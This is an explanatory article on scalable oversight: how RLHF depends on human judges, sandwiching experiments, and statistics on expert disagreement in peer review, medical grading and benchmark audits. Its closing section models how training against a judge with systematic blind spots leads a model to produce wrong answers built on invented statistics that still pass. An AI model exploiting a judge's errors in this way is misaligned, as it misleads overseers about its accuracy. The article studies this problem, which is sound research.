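# Scalable oversight when human experts cannot reliably check model answers

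## Why supervision depends on someone being able to check

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably evaluate on their own. These methods are needed because of how developers train chatbots and similar systems. A large language model, a program that learns to continue text by processing a vast amount of it, becomes a useful assistant only after further training, much of which relies on people's judgments of its answers. Those judgments steer the model toward good answers when people can recognize them, but otherwise the model is trained on a faulty signal. Most experiments pair a lay judge with a specialist who can determine the correct answer afterwards. Oversight is harder when the specialists themselves run out of time, disagree, or share a mistake.

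### From a verdict to a training signal

The standard way to train on opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers train the raw model on questions paired with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Second, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually an adapted copy of the same language model, which rates the quality of any answer with a single number. Third, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores these answers in place of the human raters, who could never read everything that training generates.

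The usual reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired contests. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true, so if raters tend to prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the fluent answer gets the higher score. This is one reason Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective".

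RLHF is now only part of this later training. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use verifiable rewards, where a program marks the answer by comparing it with a known result or by running tests. But no such program exists for many of the things people want from a model, and human judgement also enters at other points. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find it at every stage, from choosing the training data to auditing finished systems and monitoring them in use. Oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put it in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

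*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. In a simple example from *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The general idea is to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people make well. For example, a judge might get help from a second model or follow a debate between two models. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly includes tasks on which even human experts cannot produce reliable labels.

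### Four reasons why a check fails

Sometimes the judge doesn't have enough time. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a short story of some 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants could all have understood the story, but working alone they got about half the questions right, while the published figure for people with no time limit is about 94%. The pressure is similar in real oversight work, where, as Shi and colleagues note, the outputs that people must evaluate get longer and more complex with every generation of models.

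Lack of knowledge is a different problem, because a few more minutes won't help someone who has never studied the subject. In the other half of the same experiment, participants answered four-option questions from practice tests for school, university and professional exams without outside resources, and scored 57%.

The field has no settled answer to some questions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding what a research paper implies. Two competent readers who know the literature can spend a week on the paper and still reach different conclusions, and there may be no agreed standard for showing that either is wrong.

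Finally, expert judgement can be systematically wrong, so that experts agree and are all mistaken. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. The belief was widespread despite the lack of evidence, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. If a developer in 1880 had asked a panel of leading physicists to mark answers about light, the panel would have confidently and almost unanimously accepted wrong answers that assumed the aether existed.

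Later experiments corrected physicists' belief in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology. It also takes time, and developers can train a model only on the verdicts available when they train it.

Voudouris and colleagues divide the problem slightly differently, into five bottlenecks. Limited attention and throughput is roughly the time problem, and expertise-limited verification is the knowledge problem. Contested values are one source of unsettled questions, and biased, context-sensitive judgement is a source of systematic error. They also add limited counterfactual reasoning, meaning that people find it hard to work out what would have happened if a system had acted otherwise. This difficulty can arise independently of the other four, since even a patient, well-informed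 judge can face it on a question that has an answer.

### Random and systematic error

A tired rater who misreads a sentence makes a random error, which varies between occasions or judges and so averages out. A shared mistake like the aether is a systematic error. It recurs on the same kind of question, often across judges, so averaging doesn't remove it.

Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others. A majority of three judges is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. Now suppose the question misleads people, so that each judge has only a 30% chance. A majority of three is then right 22% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 2%. On this second question, adding judges makes the verdict more consistent but less accurate, and anyone who looked only at consistency would think it had improved.

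*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the human judge as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. An oversight procedure can overcome noise in H by sampling it enough times. But if H is systematically wrong on a question, the procedure has to ask different questions on which H is reliable. This is difficult because usually nobody knows where the systematic errors are.

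Psychologists know a fair amount about where such errors come from. In their workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it, and context effects, in which an irrelevant third option changes which of two others people prefer. They say that these distortions also contaminate the human feedback behind production AI systems, but that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text, so it is hard to know how large the distortions are there.

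### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A judge's errors are easier to discover on some tasks than on others. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. They take this distinction from Leike, who wrote about it in 2024 on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. On a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

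Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Whether a picture contains a bus is a fuzzy question because it is very difficult to write rules that pick out every bus and nothing else, but almost anyone can answer it by looking. Bowkis and colleagues worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is judging whether a body of evidence shows a new AI system to be safe, when most of the evidence consists of indirect tests that share assumptions.

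Crisp tasks are not always easy to check. The questions about the 5,000-word story are fairly crisp, because careful readers agree on the answers, yet people with five minutes got half of them wrong. A researcher can discover those errors by giving someone else half an hour with the story, but has no comparable way to check a contested reading of a research paper.

The word "fuzzy" had a slightly different meaning in an influential earlier post, Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called a task fuzzy if no simple program could generate an adequate training signal for it. In this sense, health advice is fuzzy even if doctors agree about it, but the game of Go is not, because a program can determine who won. The two meanings differ for tasks that specialists can judge well but a program cannot score, and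 these are the cases that matter for the reliability of experts.

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reported in January 2026 that his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had made little headway on hard fuzzy tasks, despite directing their scalable oversight research at them for much of 2025. They did not really know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for did not benefit from reasoning, so their techniques brought no improvement there. If that guess is right, part of the obstacle is a lack of suitable test cases. Researchers need answers they can trust to measure whether a technique works, and the tasks that have such answers may be unlike the ones they care about.

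### Sandwiching

If nobody can check a model's answers, it is hard to tell whether an oversight technique works. Cotra proposed a way around this problem that became the usual experimental design. Researchers pick a task at which the model's ability is sandwiched between those of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group checks whether the work is good.

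In Bowman and colleagues' full design, the non-experts understand the task and mean well but lack some skill or knowledge needed to do or supervise it unaided. They may question the model, retrain it or set several copies against each other, but they may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts step in only once the non-experts are convinced that the model performs reliably. They compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision, and the gap shows how well the technique works. If the gap is large, the researchers revise the technique and repeat the cycle, hoping to arrive at one that works on the first attempt with no expert to correct it.

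In the usual example, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that the model gives every time and supports with sensible reasons. Doctors then grade the outcome.

In the first experiment of this kind, people with a chatbot's help outscored both the chatbot and their own unaided efforts, but the experiment relaxed the design in several ways. Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and used an existing answer key in place of experts. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which removes one of the main difficulties of real oversight, recognising when a method has become good enough to trust. Finally, they excluded two of their ten participants for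 doing better alone than the model did, because sandwiching requires a model that outperforms the participants working alone.

The design is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users who lack the software expertise to verify a model's work try to steer the model towards what they want, and experts evaluate how close the result comes.

All of this assumes that the experts are right. Bowman and colleagues explicitly assume that their expert evaluators have all the skill and knowledge the task requires, and they treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. If the experts are sometimes wrong, the measurement favors techniques that reproduce their mistakes. For example, if the experts are right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a technique that always led the non-experts to the truth would appear to fail on the other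 20%, while one that led them to give the experts' answers every time, mistakes included, would get a perfect score. If the experts disagree with each other, the measured gap between non-experts and experts depends on which experts the researchers hired.

Researchers mostly deal with this by using questions that have reliable answers. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate datasets for their study of human and AI judgement and kept eight. One condition was that the reference labels come from experts or a curated answer key and be at least 90% accurate. This is sensible because they needed reliable labels to tell who was right, but it excludes questions for which no such key exists.

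Cotra anticipated this difficulty in an appendix. She assumed that a technique that helps less capable people reproduce the judgements of more capable ones has a good chance of still working once models surpass the best humans, especially if it has already worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. This is plausible for gaps in time and knowledge. One commenter on the post noted that it is easy to create non-experts for a sandwiching study by giving people who could do the task too little time or hiding some of the relevant facts. But this can't reproduce a systematic error that people share, because the experts in the study make it too. Another commenter objected that people mostly agree on the standards for judging medical advice, which was the post's example. A technique that does well there has not been tested on questions where the standards themselves are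 disputed.

### Oversight as a matter of cost

Some safety researchers think that most of the problem is a lack of time to check, rather than an inability to check. In their view, an AI system typically takes a great many actions, and people could understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it, but they can't do that for all of them. For example, an AI agent might add a feature to a large program, and a reviewer has to decide how good the change is and whether it introduces a security hole. The reviewer could probably tell with a week and a full record of what the agent did, but has only ten minutes. Scalable oversight then means getting a better verdict in those ten minutes, or reaching an equally good one faster.

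The argument for this view depends partly on which systems will matter first. If the earliest dangerous systems are not far beyond human ability, a company's whole staff, working on nothing else, could probably detect any one of their harmful actions. But each action receives only a few minutes of attention, and a harmful one could easily get past that. The view also raises practical questions that a yes-or-no framing hides, such as whether a careful process can produce enough labels and whether they arrive soon enough to be useful during training.

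Money fixes some failures of checking more easily than others. Developers can pay for more time, and they can make up for much missing knowledge by paying specialists. But money helps with unsettled questions and systematic errors only if it buys new evidence. Paying the physicists of 1880 to think about the aether for another month would probably have changed little, while the experiment of 1887 did change something. A reader of Irving's post raised a version of this problem, asking how anyone could measure a human judge's error rate on questions that have no true answers to compare with. The reply was that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time will give more accurate answers, which can help estimate how often the ordinary judge is wrong.

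## How far experts agree, and what agreement shows

When researchers have no true answers to compare with, they usually measure agreement between experts. They have two experts judge the same items separately and count how often the verdicts match. In several large studies where the experts chose between only two options, they agreed on 70% to 80% of items. What researchers can infer about accuracy from such a figure depends on whether the experts make their mistakes independently or tend to make the same ones.

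### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The share of items on which two judges give the same verdict is their raw agreement. NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, measured it in 2014, when the programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report what happened to the 166 papers that went all the way through both:

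| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, accepting 22 and rejecting 101, so their raw agreement was 74%. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, because each committee rejected about three papers in four. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have accepted 0.259 × 0.265 = 7% of the papers and both would have rejected 0.741 × 0.735 = 54%, for a total agreement of 61%.

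Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two committees, kappa is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Researchers generally regard 0.6 or more as substantial agreement.

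Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common each verdict is, as *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* notes. Suppose two judges independently check answers for flaws, each with 90% accuracy. They agree on 82% of answers however common the flaws are. At the same accuracy, their kappa is 0.64 if half the answers have a flaw but only 0.25 if 5% do.

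The agreement rate also depends on how agreement is counted. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists each scored 199 lung cancer cases for how many of the tumour cells carried a particular protein. All three agreed in 62% of cases, while any two agreed in 75%. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two judges, was 0.61. All these figures describe the same verdicts, so comparing the 62% with another study's rate for pairs would wrongly suggest that these pathologists were unusually inconsistent.

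### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose two judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Their agreement is therefore

A = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

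Agreement of 70% then implies that each judge is right about 82% of the time, and agreement of 90% implies about 95%. Each judge's accuracy is higher than the agreement rate because only one of them has to be wrong for them to disagree. The equation also has a second solution, 18% when agreement is 70%, because two judges who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

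The two judges may differ in accuracy. If their accuracies are p and q, their agreement rate A satisfies 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Agreement of 70% is consistent with two judges who are each right 82% of the time, with one at 90% and the other at 75%, or with one at 100% and the other at 70%.

The assumption of independence matters much more. Suppose two experts share a misconception that makes them both wrong on 20% of the questions, and each is independently right on 90% of the rest. They agree on all of the first group and on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the second, so their overall agreement is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 85.6%. The formula gives an estimated accuracy of 92% for that level of agreement, but their true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

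Without the misconception, the same two experts would have agreed on 82% of the questions and been right on 90%. Sharing it made them agree more often but less accurate. If they then discussed their answers and corrected all their separate mistakes, while still sharing the misconception, they would agree on every question and be right on 80%.

When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question that has an answer, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of questions, their average error rate must therefore be at least 15%, whether or not their errors are independent. Agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, because two judges who always agree could be wrong about everything. Cortes and Lawrence make this point about their own conference. If both committees had picked papers by the number of references, their decisions would have been consistent but not correct. They add that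 when some errors are unavoidable, a little variation may be a good thing, since it can stop one type of paper from losing out every time.

AI judges can also agree for the wrong reasons. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, asked two people and five models to decide, for 90 items, whether later papers had answered a given research question, partly addressed it, asked it again or ignored it. The two people barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.17. The models agreed with the professional annotator about as poorly, at 0.17 to 0.26, but the leading models agreed with each other at 0.60. Testing the models only against each other would have made them look far more reliable than the comparison with people suggests. Mao blames the categories more than the judges, because even careful people could not apply them consistently.

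Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, found that lay raters shared a blind spot when judging chatbot replies to upset people. The lay raters' majority verdict picked up only 60% of the replies that both clinically trained raters had identified as endorsing the user's own account of what had happened and who was in the wrong. Because this was a majority verdict, one careless rater can't explain the misses. Chi and colleagues could detect the gap only because they had clinicians' ratings for comparison.

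### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing AI models. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to it, and each question is supposed to have one short answer that experts in the field accept. Specialists who checked the official answers disputed a good many of them, even though experts should find it easier to agree on short answers than on how to grade essays.

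*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature. FutureHouse put 321 questions to one of its agents and to independent specialists. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, give or take 3.7 points, and supported around 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have only ever made five atoms of it, that chemists expect it to be a solid, and that published accounts of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

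The organisers' selection method probably contributed to the errors. They accepted only questions that leading models failed, and when the official answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly was counted as failing. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, which produced about 13,000 questions for human review. If each attempt was a different question and contributors had the wrong answer to only 5% of them, nearly all of those 3,500 faulty questions would stump the models, and they would make up about 27% of the 13,000. Human reviewers would then have to catch them, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology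 answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

The makers' own audits gave lower figures. They recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, removed or revised the kinds of question that caused problems, and repeated the audit with a new sample of 200. When an auditor flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The makers' final estimate of the "expert disagreement rate" was 15.4% for the public set. In response to the outside criticism, they also reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%.

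Much of the gap between 18% and 29% seems to come from the rule for counting. The exam's makers report that if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, the rate on their health-related subset rises from 18% to 25%. That accounts for 7 of the 11 points, and the remaining 4 are close to FutureHouse's margin of error. The makers prefer the lower figure because reviewers sometimes missed evidence that a colleague knew about, such as a decades-old paper confirming the official answer. They also say that some questions draw on contributors' unpublished laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. In addition, they say that some outside reviewers looked for a source proving an answer when the question only asked for the most plausible option.

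These are reasonable points, though they don't all favour the official answers. Other experts can't check an answer supported only by one contributor's experience. A question's author knows it best but also has a reason to defend it, because an accepted question brought co-authorship and possibly a prize of up to $5,000. A consensus that includes the author may therefore clear some questions that are wrong. The true error rate on these subjects could plausibly lie anywhere between the two figures, or perhaps outside them.

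Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, rechecked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, and several models attempted each question eight times to see whether they reproduced the official answer. In-house experts then made the decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Two separate teams of experts proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and 1,143 passed after revision. The other 689 remain uncertain because settling them would require a specialist the team did not have, an authoritative source, or agreement among experts who disagree.

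The team left a question unchanged only if it saw no serious risk of ambiguity, and its list of defects includes missing assumptions and misleading notation as well as wrong answers. So it doesn't follow that nearly three quarters of the original answers were wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Some of that rise may come from the method, since the team used disagreement between the models and the official answers to find suspect questions. But the size of the change shows how much a faulty answer key can affect a model's measured ability.

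### Physicians grading health answers

Patients' questions are more like what people actually ask chatbots. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to such questions, includes verdicts by physicians. For each verdict, a physician read a conversation and marked whether the reply met one criterion. The criteria covered, for example, when to refer someone to emergency care and when to ask for more information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

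Differences in strictness between physicians explain very little of the disagreement. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, against 15.8% for the criterion. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. They also found no reliable difference between any two medical specialties. The remaining 81.8% of the variation includes real differences in quality between the replies, so Borgohain and Mariathas make too strong a claim when they attribute most of it to physicians reacting differently to particular cases.

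Disagreement did vary with what the physicians knew about the patient. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 28.0% of those where a missing fact or an ambiguous phrase left the situation unclear. They split on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself. One possible reason medical uncertainty made so little difference is that physicians can agree on how a reply should handle an open question, for example by admitting that the evidence is mixed, even if they would treat the patient differently.

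However, the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it comes from something else. Disagreement is also hard to predict. A statistical model that used features such as reply length and the wording of the criterion ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. An organisation that wanted to send only the contentious cases to a larger panel would have trouble finding them in advance.

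Agreement also depends on the form of the question. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to judge 300 answers to real patients' questions. A third of the answers came from physicians and the rest from two language models. Three physicians judged each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated the risks, sometimes rating the answer as a whole and sometimes rating up to six of its sentences one at a time.

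Judging answers sentence by sentence raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. A physician can check a factual claim within one sentence, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Agreement about risks was low either way, perhaps because judging risk means noticing what an answer leaves out. Rating by sentence also took almost eight minutes an answer instead of four, although Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences gave much the same results as rating six.

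These figures are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that judges who guess would choose every option equally often. It gives a higher number than Cohen's kappa when one verdict is much more common than the others. The NeurIPS committees of 2014, for instance, would score 0.48 on Randolph's measure instead of 0.33. If most of the sentences were correct, part of the 0.9 may reflect how often physicians marked sentences as correct. The difference between the two methods is therefore more informative than the absolute values.

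### Professionals comparing finished work

Much professional work has no correct answer, only better and worse versions. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, which take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, people from the relevant occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. A comparison took them more than an hour on average, but they agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

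If one of the two pieces really is better and the experts err independently, the formula gives each expert an accuracy of 82%. Both conditions are doubtful here. The experts often judged style, format and appearance as well as correctness, and two competent people can weigh these differently without either being wrong. They could also sometimes guess where a piece came from, because one model favoured em dashes and another occasionally named itself. A shared opinion about AI writing could then bias their verdicts in the same direction.

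Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. They describe this as only 5 points below the agreement between humans. The version of the formula for unequal judges gives a slightly wider gap, with the grader right about 75% of the time and the experts 82%. Even this may overstate the grader's accuracy, because it was trained to judge as the experts do and may have learned some of their errors.

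### Two committees judging the same papers

The NeurIPS experiment comes closer than any of these to a full expert process. Each committee had several reviewers led by a senior academic, authors could reply to criticism, and the reviewers discussed each paper before a decision. In 2021 the conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%, which makes kappa about 0.34. This is almost the same as in 2014, although the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold.

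The disagreement rate was much higher among accepted papers than the overall 23%. One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, but would have accepted only 15% of the papers that the other rejected. These rates differ because accepted papers are a minority, so the same 203 disagreements make up a much larger share of them. Agreement was lowest on which papers deserved the more prestigious presentation slots. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these slots, and only three papers were on both lists, which was just 8% better than chance.

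*The Review Lottery* (2026) suggests that this happens at more than one conference. It models reviews and decisions from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another machine learning conference, to estimate how often two committees would disagree. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real ones at NeurIPS in 2021.

Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as the sum of a part shared by all reviewers of the paper, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Differences in generosity were a small factor, as they were among the HealthBench physicians. About half of the remaining variation in scores came from individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers.

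They also compared the papers' scores with their later citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores did not correlate significantly with citations after seven years. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores did tend to have more citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but these results suggest that the committees could recognise weak papers without being able to tell which of the good ones would matter.

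### A classic case from diagnosis

Medical researchers have measured disagreement for much longer. In a well-known 2015 study of breast biopsies, Elmore, Longton and colleagues compared pathologists' readings with a reference diagnosis. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the pathologists matched the reference 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a category of abnormal cells between harmless tissue and cancer.

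The reference diagnosis was itself a product of expert judgement. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* reports that three experienced breast pathologists first read each sample alone. When they did not all agree, they settled on a diagnosis through a modified Delphi process, a structured procedure in which experts revise their opinions over several rounds. The result is probably more accurate than one pathologist's reading, but any error that all three pathologists shared would go undetected. The 48% therefore measures how closely pathologists match a panel's opinion, not how accurately they identify disease, which is what a patient would want to know.

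### Comparing the figures

The breast biopsy result and the audits of Humanity's Last Exam compare experts with a reference or an official answer, so they don't belong beside figures for two experts of equal standing. The studies of two-way verdicts are easier to put together:

| Verdict | Who judged | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a paper, 2014 | Two committees, 166 papers | 74% | 0.33 |
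| Accept or reject a paper, 2021 | Two committees, 882 papers | 77% | 0.34 |
| Health answer meets a criterion or not | Usually two physicians, 29,511 cases | about 78% | about 0.36 |
| Which piece of work is better | Professionals, 220 tasks | 71% | about 0.42 |

The last two kappa values are rough estimates. The HealthBench physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so by chance alone they would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. The GDPval calculation assumes that each piece of work was equally likely to win, which puts chance agreement at 50%.

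The professionals have the lowest raw agreement in the table but the highest kappa. They agreed less often than the physicians, but they were also less likely to agree by chance. None of the four kappa values is close to 0.6, the level researchers regard as substantial agreement, even though all the judges were specialists working in their own field.

### Where disagreement comes from, and what reduces it

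Some disagreement between experts arises because individual experts are inconsistent. In a follow-up to the biopsy research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists read the same samples twice and gave the same diagnosis both times in only 53% of atypia cases. A pathologist who often disagrees with their own earlier reading will also often disagree with other pathologists. Nobody has tested the HealthBench physicians for this kind of inconsistency, because none of them graded the same case twice.

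An expert can also overlook something that another finds. After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers of disputed papers what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an error in a proof or an earlier paper with much the same result. Discussion should work well on this kind of disagreement, since people usually recognise an error in a proof once someone points it out. The audit of Humanity's Last Exam supports this, because a process with several reviewers and a reply from the author reduced the share of disputed questions from 25% to 18%.

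Discussion can't supply missing information that none of the experts has. If a patient hasn't given their age or medications, two physicians may make different assumptions and grade the reply accordingly. In HealthBench, disagreement was twice as high where something was missing or unclear, which fits this explanation. But nobody supplied the missing facts to see whether the physicians would agree, and conversations that leave things out may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

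Ambiguous questions are the easiest to repair, because someone can rewrite them. Most of the 1,832 questions that failed the first check in HLE-Verified passed after revision, although the repairs covered wrong answers as well as unclear wording. Bologna and colleagues reduced ambiguity by having each sentence of an answer graded separately, so that a physician doesn't have to decide, for example, how much one error should count in an answer with five correct sentences.

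Instructions help less when experts apply different standards. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study had a detailed written guide with definitions and examples for all three qualities, yet they agreed well only on some of them. Similarly, the trials of DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, gave clinicians structured criteria for each diagnosis, but kappa for major depression was still only 0.28. Written criteria have to use words such as "significant" or "relevant", and each expert has to decide what qualifies.

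Much of the disagreement at NeurIPS may come from drawing the line in slightly different places. In 48% of the replies to the survey, the senior reviewer said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement. Reviewers had also noted at the time which of their decisions could easily go the other way. Beygelzimer and colleagues recounted the conflicts, leaving out cases where one committee rejected a paper and the other gave it an ordinary acceptance if either had marked its decision as a close call. The rate of conflicting decisions fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. A forced choice between two options can make a small difference of opinion look like a contradiction, and a scale or a "not sure" option would show how small it is.

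The remaining disagreement is real dispute, where experts have the same facts, understand the question and still disagree. In 45% of the replies, the senior reviewer had read the other committee's reasons and stood by the original decision. Only 7% thought the other committee was right. Some of this may be stubbornness, as Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge, and people who had done a careful job may have been more likely to reply.

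Discussion barely increased agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 in the initial reviews and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had discussed the papers. Some authors had put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have lowered the second figure slightly. But for 24 papers, one committee unanimously favoured acceptance and the other unanimously favoured rejection, a disagreement that would not have been visible with only one committee.

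## What training does with a judge's mistakes

A judge's mistake in a test makes one verdict wrong, but in training it also changes the model, because training makes the model give more of the kinds of answers that the judge approves. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the judge accepts, so the kind of mistake can matter more than its frequency.

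### Two judges with the same error rate

Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the errors are random, every wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing. A right answer is then 9.5 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so training favours right answers.

A second judge also passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. But the wrong answers it passes are always those that rest on an invented statistic, which make up a tenth of all wrong answers. The two judges would have the same error rate in an audit before training. Yet training with the second judge favours invented statistics, because answers that rest on them always pass, while right answers pass only 95% of the time.

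The effect builds slowly. Suppose half of the model's answers are right at first. In each round, the developers keep the answers that the judge passes and train the model to give right and wrong answers in the same proportions as in the kept set.

| Rounds of training | Right answers, random errors | Right answers, systematic errors | Answers passed, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 53% |
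| 1 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 86% | 96% |
| 45 | nearly 100% | 50% | 98% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 6% | nearly 100% |

After one round, the two judges have produced equally accurate models. From then on, the second judge's model gets worse, while the share of its answers that pass keeps rising. The audit's error rate is also out of date by then, because the only wrong answers left are the ones with invented statistics, and the second judge accepts every one of them.

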